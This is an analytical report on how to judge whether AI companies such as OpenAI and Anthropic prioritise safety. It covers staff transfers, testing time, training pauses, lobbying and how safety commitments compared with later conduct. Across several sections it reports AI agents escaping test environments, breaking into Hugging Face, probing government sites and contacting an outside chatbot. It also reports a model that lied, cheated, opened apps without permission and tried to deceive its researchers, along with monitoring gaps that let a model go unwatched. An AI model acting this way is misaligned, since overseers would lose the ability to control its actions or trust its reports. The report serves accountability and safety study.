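Moving staff to safety work from teams that make models more capable is better evidence of priorities than hiring new safety staff, because the capabilities teams lose people. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from such teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn. Without knowing how big those teams were, outsiders can't tell whether this is a third of the people advancing Anthropic's models or a twentieth. Anthropic could also undo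 the effect by hiring replacements. An outsider could check both points by asking for the size of each team before the transfers and six months after them.

### What counts as safety work

All of these shares depend on what the company calls safety. The table below lists everyone whose work might count as safety at an invented company with 1,000 employees.

| Work at the invented company | Staff | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
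|---|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing models from pursuing unintended goals | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering harmful requests and answers | 30 | No | Yes |
| Protecting models and computers from theft | 35 | No | Yes |
| Protecting users' data and stopping fraud | 25 | No | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions and make fewer factual errors | 20 | No | Yes |
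| **Total** | | **40 (4%)** | **150 (15%)** |

A press officer could quote 15% and a critic 4%, and the staff list would support both figures. The broad figure can also hide a change of priorities. If the company moved 30 of the 40 people in the narrow count to filtering, the broad share would stay at 15% while the narrow share fell from 4% to 1%.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because customers want a model that follows instructions and gets its facts right, so a company that cared only about sales would pay for that work too. It would also pay for some security, since a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a danger. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams in response to its models' escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). "Reliability" might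 mean preventing models from doing things nobody asked for, or keeping the service online.

An assessment of how well protected the public is should count everything that reduces risk, whatever the motive. To judge a company's priorities, though, readers should give most weight to work that a purely commercial company would not fund, such as research on dangers that no customer has met yet. Filtering might therefore count for a great deal as protection but very little as evidence of priorities.

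*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, studied this problem in research results. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They gathered dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis to calculate a single capability score for each model. This method finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. They then measured how closely the capability score correlated with the models' results on various safety tests.

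Many of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. More capable models tended to score higher on a popular test of truthfulness and on one of ethical knowledge, so a company could report progress on both simply by building a bigger model. Results on some other tests, including one for social bias, had little to do with capability. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a safety test report its correlation with capability.

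A high correlation does not prove that a test is worthless. A model that understands a doctor's question better may give less harmful advice. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work had nothing in common. The models in the study are long out of date. The method could still help classify projects. If a team's results improve whenever the company trains a larger model, the team's budget is poor evidence of a separate commitment to safety.

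By 2026 the problem had become harder because companies also defended capability research as safety work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki could be right that defenders need strong models, but a company that used this argument to classify projects as safety work could count almost its entire research budget as safety spending.

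### Published research

Anyone can count published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research articles from 2017 to 2022. Most of those articles came from universities, so the figure is rough context for the companies' output rather than a standard to judge them by.

A company's share of safety papers is harder to interpret because the company chooses what to publish. Suppose a company writes 50 papers a year on safety and 450 on making models more capable. If it publishes them all, safety makes up 10%. If it then decides to keep 400 of the capability papers secret from its rivals, the share rises to 50%, although no researcher has changed subject. Splitting one safety study into three papers also raises the share. But publishing safety work can go against a company's interests, because a paper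 showing that its own model deceives people is embarrassing, and rivals can use a new safety method for free. The number of papers that report a serious fault in a product still on sale would therefore be a better indicator of priorities than the total number of safety papers.

### Days of testing before release

Time is short before a launch, and longer safety tests can delay it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

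The number of days a company spends testing a model is a poor measure of how much it prioritises safety unless the company also discloses how much testing took place in them. Suppose a model has a fault that appears at random, on average once in every 60 days of ordinary use. A week of ordinary use has an 11% chance of revealing it, and 60 days have a 63% chance. If automated testing packs ten times as much use into each day, the chance in a week rises to 69%.

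Some faults don't appear in short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. During limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that the standard pre-release tests had missed. Automation helps less with such faults, because a thousand one-hour tests don't show how one model behaves over a thousand hours of work.

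Outsiders usually learn how long testing lasted from leaks. A company can make testing look longer by counting time spent on an early version of the model or days when testers were waiting for access. The most useful figures would be the number of working days testers had with the released version and the number of days between their final results and the launch. A gap of one day would suggest that nobody expected the results to change the decision to launch.

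### Delays and pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least five delays or pauses between August and the end of November 2026. Each time, the company gave something up, but motives other than safety were also plausible.

| Disclosed in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18, OpenAI | Two weeks of one kind of training; largest planned run on hold | Smaller training runs and product work | Safeguards had to keep up with more capable models | Repairing its reputation; excusing disappointing results |
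| About September 1, Anthropic | Some training | Sales and other training | Its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions | Reassuring customers and lawmakers |
| September 25, OpenAI | Training of its latest models | ChatGPT and services for developers | It needed additional safeguards | Bad publicity; shortage of computing power |
| September 28, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of other GPT-6 models | The model did not meet its safety standard | Avoiding a flawed product; a White House meeting the next day |
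| November 30, Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales | Better security and alignment | Convenient timing; influence on rivals and lawmakers |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on models it meant to release. Its reasons were the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of an AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. But the framework requires safeguards during development at that level, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Without the pause, OpenAI would have broken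 its own rules weeks after a notorious accident, which made b unusually large.

Yicai reported two more cynical explanations from people online, that the pause was marketing or that "safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The pause may have been an excuse, but it would be an odd way to calm investors who were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth. The marketing theory has the same weakness, unless customers value caution more than new features. Sam Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so it was hard to see at the time how much OpenAI was giving up.

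KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the September pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Beijing Business Today reported a more recent incident, on September 20, in which an agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one. This is better evidence of its priorities than the pause, because starting again discards work that a pause would keep. How much better depends on how far the run had got, which only OpenAI knows.

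OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service because Astra was so popular. Computers that are not training a model can often serve paying customers instead, so pausing may have cost OpenAI less than usual. Records of what the computers did during the pause would settle this.

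Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Gangwar describes the launch as cancelled, while NPR describes it as delayed.

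Safety was probably a real motive for holding the model back, since OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. But a company with purely commercial aims might have done the same, because few businesses would pay for an agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had less to lose by waiting. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's president was due at the White House with other AI executives. The decision would have been much stronger evidence of the company's priorities if the model had been safe to use but dangerous to people who would never be customers.

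Anthropic's delay in November is different because the company says no incident caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

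Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Yicai. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, selling it six weeks later would cost about $750 million in revenue. The loss may be smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. OpenAI also slowed down that autumn, and a delay costs less when a rival is also delayed.

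On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that someone at Anthropic would probably expose a fake pause. That is reasonable, but it relies on insiders being willing to speak. Anthropic could answer the question by showing an auditor its October schedule for the computers and the record of how it used them in November and December.

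Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading on November 19, following a sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The announcement risked annoying new shareholders, but making it before the sale would have been stronger evidence that Anthropic prioritises safety, because it might have lowered the share price. Amodei is also campaigning for other companies and Congress to slow AI development, and the delay supports that campaign. This motive is compatible with safety if he believes in the campaign, but slower rivals would also be good for Anthropic's business.

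He reported two other decisions that may have cost more immediate revenue. Anthropic delayed the general release of new models until it had improved the software that detects misuse, and it limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The limit on staff is especially interesting because it slows the company's own research and customers would not notice it. OpenAI made a similar choice when it paused staff access to its long-running model. It announced the pause on July 20, a day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so public anger over the breach cannot explain the pause. However, both companies chose to publicise these decisions, and outsiders don't know how often they decided the other way.

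Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Predictable rules would make delays easier to interpret. If a company registers its training and release dates with an outside body in advance, and states which test results would change them, it can't later present an ordinary postponement as a sacrifice for safety. The register would also reveal launches that went ahead on time despite a bad result, which companies seldom announce.

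### Lobbying for and against binding rules

Lobbying shows whether a company will accept limits it cannot drop when they become inconvenient. US federal disclosure forms list how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, which could have paid for lobbying for stronger or weaker rules. Letters to legislators are more informative, especially those asking for specific changes to a bill.

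In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, replied in a letter to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith", Goldman reported. A company can care about safety and still think a particular bill is bad. One way to test whether its objection was sincere is to see if it later supports a similar bill without the fault it objected to.

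A company may also support a rule without giving anything up. It may already meet the requirement, and may welcome the expense the rule imposes on smaller rivals. It may back a bill that it expects to fail, or support regulation in speeches while a trade association opposes it. Pachocki has endorsed making safety frameworks mandatory, with outside enforcement, but OpenAI would give something up only if a bill had a chance of passing and OpenAI worked to pass it.

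Political donations are also evidence of priorities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a group set up in 2025 that campaigns against state regulation of AI. He gave his own money, so the donation is evidence about one of OpenAI's leaders and not necessarily about the company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

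Extracts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei's November essay went beyond general support. He proposed that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. The second proposal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because a company seeking rules for its own protection would want obeying them to shield it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

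Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones, but Amodei recommends that legislation require more than 60, Rojas reported. Waiting 60 days would hurt Anthropic more if its rivals did not have to wait too, which is a defence against any charge of hypocrisy. The difference suggests that the company will accept a delay of about two weeks on its own and would accept two months if everyone had to. If Congress takes up such a bill, Anthropic's requests for amendments will show whether it still wants the longer wait.

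## Safety commitments compared with later conduct

A promise gives outsiders a written standard to compare with what a company later does, whereas a delay or a donation can have many motives. Since 2023, AI companies have made many safety promises in letters to governments, safety frameworks and blog posts. They have kept a fair number, but several of those they broke, reworded or left too vague to check would have been expensive to keep.

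### How to score a promise

A scorer can rate how checkable a promise is before looking at any results. One simple method gives the promise 0 to 2 points each for how specific it is, whether it has a deadline, and whether outsiders could observe the result. A promise to publish a safety framework by February 10, 2025 gets all six points, while a promise to "prioritise safety research" gets one at most, because almost any amount of research would satisfy it.

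Some promises depend on a condition rather than a deadline, such as "we will stop training if the model can do X". If the company decides whether the condition has been met, it can keep the promise and continue training by never concluding that the model can do X.

The scorer then looks up what happened and records the promise as kept, kept late, reworded, broken or impossible to check. "Reworded" means the company changed or withdrew the text before the promise could bind it. The scorer should judge the company's conduct against the original wording, because staff, customers and legislators relied on it. The scorer needs to save a copy of that wording, since companies replace old versions on their websites.

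Suppose a company has made 20 promises. It kept eight on time and three late, reworded three and broke one, and nobody can check the other five. Its press officer could say that it broke one promise in 20, and a critic could say that it kept only eight on time. The share kept on time is between 40% and 65%, depending on how many of the other five were kept on time.

Well-known failures are a biased sample of AI companies' safety promises. Suppose companies keep 90 of 100 promises, and journalists report half of the broken ones but only 2% of the kept ones. They will report about five broken promises and about two kept ones, so readers could easily conclude that AI companies break most of their promises. Companies create the opposite bias when they announce the promises they have kept. A fair count requires a full list of promises and the outcome of each. It should also include the number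 of promises each company made, because a company can avoid breaking promises by making none.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most systematic count covers eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies made them in September 2023, and Apple did in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes/no indicators taken from the original text of the commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scores 1 on an indicator if its own documents show that it did what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

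The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what the commitments required.

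Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise those rewards.

Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the indicator closest to safety culture. To earn it, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection had built safety assessments into their launch preparations. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not get this point.

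A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under one commitment on public reporting, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators on model weights, so companies can disclose something useful. Some of the other signatories mostly do not develop models. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it required little of a company that never built one.

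The high scores need similar caution. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they had no models that produce either. Every company reported what its main model could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. Wang and colleagues credited useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

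Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. About half the scores were positive, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The vagueness of the commitments therefore had a large effect on the scoring. The whole group settled the disagreements and published its reasons. The researchers' main criticism is that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments. The White House accord of September 2026 is better in this respect because it at least includes dates.

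### The Seoul commitments of 2024

A year later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made promises that were easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, which gave the sixteen companies almost nine months. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined on February 7, 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

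The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, runs a tracker that compares the companies' frameworks with the Seoul text. Just after the deadline, it found that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. This standard is demanding enough that most companies could fail it even if the industry did most of what it promised. For example, if a promise has five parts and a company has an independent 85% chance of keeping each one, it has only a 44% chance of keeping all five.

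METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a more lenient count. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from 12 companies, while the commitments had 20 signatories. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. The six original signatories without a framework on METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

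METR also recorded what the 12 frameworks contain. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development, but only six have both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Seoul, the companies had promised neither to develop nor to deploy models with intolerable risks, so half of the published frameworks left out something they had agreed to. METR's list shows what the frameworks cover but shows little about their quality, because a framework gets credit for an element however weakly the company words it.

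xAI met the February deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, more than three months late. Outsiders could see this because the promise had a date and the result was public, which is probably why xAI's lateness is better known than that of companies whose promises had no dates.

Reports on individual models were also late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. Judging the first two cases depends on the definitions of "release" and "frontier model", which a careful promise would have included.

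### Promises that companies kept

OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the White House to share information with governments, and in 2024 both signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. Wang and colleagues found no other company that had met their indicator for this commitment.

OpenAI also kept a promise it made in July 2026 to publish a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. It published the report on August 26, about five weeks after disclosing its role. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their own findings on the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI's report was embarrassing, and a company that wanted the episode forgotten could have found legal reasons to delay it. But the breach was already notorious, so breaking the promise would have hurt OpenAI too.

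In May 2025, Anthropic kept a promise that carried more commercial risk. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those safeguards. The new filters risked blocking legitimate questions about biology, and paying customers dislike that. This is good evidence that the policy affected a launch, although Anthropic had made one of the requirements easier to meet eight days earlier.

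### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. People often remember the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been far more.

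To see the difference, suppose that OpenAI had secured 1 unit of computing power when it made the pledge, and that the amount it used tripled each year:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years

The pledge was for 20% of the first unit, or 0.2 units. Full delivery would therefore have been 0.5% of the four-year total of 40 units. Spread evenly, it would have been 5% of OpenAI's computing power in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth. A fifth of the total would have been 8 units, 40 times as much. The pledge's wording could also mean a fifth of the machines OpenAI had in 2023, for each of the four years, which would be 0.8 units, still only 2% of the total.

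The team apparently did not get even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team soon afterwards, with more than three of the four years left.

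OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet its pledge, and it could argue that it already devotes far more computing power to safety than it promised. If monitoring takes up 6% of OpenAI's total computing power, as assumed earlier, it would use 1.6 units in the fourth year of this example, eight times the entire pledge. But monitoring current models is different from the research that OpenAI promised to support.

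OpenAI appears to have broken the promise as the team understood it, but outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have never seen the allocation records. The pledge included a precise percentage without defining the total it applied to. A more useful pledge would set a share of each year's computing power, list the kinds of work that count, and let an auditor see the records.

### The clause to halt development

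OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. It requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promised that if a model's hacking ability became Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had defined safeguards and security standards suited to that level.

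A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) asked whether the models in the July breach had met this test. Several experts thought they had, or that OpenAI should explain why they had not. The answer depends on how one interprets each part of the test.

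| Part of the test | Evidence that the models met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws of all severity levels | The agents used several previously unknown flaws | The most severe kind might mean control of a computer's operating system at the deepest level |
| Many well-protected critical systems | They broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face | These may be too few, and some logins were already exposed online |
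| A new attack, given only a general goal | Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face or how to do it | Hundreds of agents worked together, while the test refers to a single model |

The case is strongest on the second condition. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of its own test. The objection about hundreds of agents is weak, since anyone who had the model could run hundreds of copies. It is fairer to question whether Hugging Face was protected well enough, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that it wasn't after using the word "hardened".

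OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question directly. When it first disclosed its role, OpenAI said it would take the results of its investigation to its internal advisory group under the framework. On September 1 it said another model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, so it had not publicly given that designation to the model behind the breach.

OpenAI did stop work on the model mainly responsible. It had reportedly shut down the related workloads by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. If the clause applied only to that model, OpenAI did roughly what it had promised without admitting that it had to. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, had also played a smaller part. A Critical rating for Sol would have been much more expensive, so OpenAI had a reason to avoid the question.

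Astra was a clearer test of the clause. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and let the rest continue.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run on August 28, declared Astra Critical on September 1, and released the model on September 3. OpenAI had therefore resumed the run and judged its safeguards sufficient before it formally decided that Astra had reached Critical, the level at which development should halt.

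This probably satisfies the wording of the clause, which required OpenAI only to *specify* suitable standards before continuing. The company did that in August and then spent weeks meeting them. But many readers would have understood "halt further development" to mean more than a partial pause. OpenAI also had sole control over whether the clause was triggered. An internal group advises on which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

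A similar dispute had arisen in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for hacking capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards meant to stop the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it had complied with the law, including California's SB 53. The models that broke into Hugging Face had worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could not easily use the same argument for them.

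The law did not settle the later case either, because the July breach fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An independent body with access to the test results could have ruled on whether the model was Critical. Without one, outsiders argued about the wording of a document that OpenAI had written and could change.

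### How Anthropic's policy changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy sorted models by level of danger, and Anthropic promised not to train or release models at a higher level until it had the safeguards for that level. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

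In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy to make it more flexible and to apply what it had learned in the first year. The new version included an exception that was much more likely to apply. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic also disclosed that it had sometimes fallen short of the first version, for example by finishing a set of tests three days late. This lapse was small, and few outsiders would have known of it if the company hadn't disclosed it.

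On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of danger so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it would soon have to meet it, though it may have concluded that the original wording was unrealistic, since insiders with a lot of access are hard to stop. The company had also promised in 2023 to define its fourth level before it reached the third, but by May 2025 the policy no longer included this promise.

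Anthropic made the largest revision in February 2026, when it dropped its categorical promise not to train models that its safeguards could not cover. Time magazine reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In return, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models and a plan for improving safety.

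Anthropic's reasons were that its rivals had not accepted similar limits and governments had done little to impose them. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the security measures for higher levels alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training while competitors raced ahead.

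One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's 2024 version set it at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The company estimated that "effective" computing power, which also counts better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35) in one year. It applied if Anthropic either observed such a speed-up or expected one.

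On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its general rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement counts in Anthropic's favour because a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of meeting the threshold could have waited for firmer evidence, and because false statements in such a filing can be expensive. But Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later, and an AI company about to sell shares has an obvious commercial reason to tell investors that its research is speeding up.

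The consequences of reaching this threshold had also become less strict. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights against theft by state-backed hackers. After the February 2026 revision, it no longer treated such measures as a fixed condition for continuing on its own. Later in November, it still delayed pretraining its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. Anthropic was apparently more cautious than its weakened policy required, but outsiders could not have relied on this in advance.

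### When a revision amounts to breaking a promise

Both companies defend their revisions as a response to what they have learned. All 12 frameworks that METR examined allow for updates, and a company that still followed a 2023 document word for word in 2026 would sometimes be careless. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. After the breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools, an improvement that a rule against revisions would have prevented.

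New evidence is a convincing reason to change a safety commitment when it concerns the danger. Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that scores 60% on a biology test, and researchers then show that the test measures only textbook knowledge. Replacing the test preserves the purpose of the promise. If the company instead drops the threshold because a rival has released a model that scores 70%, the danger is the same as before, and the only change is that withholding a model would put the company at a greater competitive disadvantage.

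OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the April 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this ignored the circumstances in which people use AI. OpenAI could still address persuasion through its rules for users, so the revision mostly moved the commitment elsewhere. But rules for users do not stop a launch, so the new arrangement was probably weaker.

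The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Some of Anthropic's reasons in 2026 were also about competition. Such reasons can be sincere and even correct, since the public may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is most valuable when rivals carry on. A company that intended to keep the promise only if others joined should have written that condition into it from the start.

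The timing and direction of changes to safety commitments can also indicate how much a company prioritises safety. Critics have time to object if a company loosens a rule two years before it applies, but if it does so eight days before, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has just found out that it would fail to meet the rule. If new evidence were equally likely to call for stricter or looser rules, five changes in a row would all loosen them only about 3% of the time. The record is mixed. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August 2026, and Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training while promising more disclosure.

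OpenAI announced in August that it was also rewriting the framework itself, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The safest approach would be to exempt models already in training from any change that loosens a rule, and to publish what the old version would have required of them. Anthropic would then have had to meet its original security standard for Claude Opus 4 or admit that it could not. OpenAI's promise to halt would still apply to the models it was training when it announced the rewrite.

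The table applies the scoring method to some of the main promises, with 0 to 2 points in each of the three middle columns.

| Promise | Specific | Deadline or trigger | Observable | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen companies (2023–24): protect model weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | Mostly impossible to check; 11 scored zero for public evidence |
| Sixteen companies (2023–24): report what their models can do | 1 | 1 | 2 | Kept by all 16 for their main model |
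| Sixteen companies (2024): publish a safety framework before the French summit | 2 | 2 | 2 | Ten had published one by December 2025, at least one of them late |
| xAI (February 2025): finish its framework within three months | 2 | 2 | 2 | Kept more than three months late |
| OpenAI (2023): 20% of the computing power secured to date | 1 | 2 | 0 | Broken, according to people familiar with the team; impossible to check fully, and formally open until July 2027 |
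| OpenAI (2025): halt development at Critical, applied to the model behind the July breach | 1 | 1 | 1 | Disputed; OpenAI stopped the model but did not publicly rate it Critical |
| OpenAI (2025): halt development at Critical, applied to Astra | 1 | 1 | 1 | Probably kept to the letter, with a partial pause |
| OpenAI (July 2026): publish a technical report on the breach | 2 | 0 | 2 | Kept in August |
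| Anthropic (2023): define the fourth level of danger before reaching the third | 2 | 1 | 2 | Reworded |
| Anthropic (2024): stronger safeguards for models that might help make weapons | 2 | 1 | 1 | Kept in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
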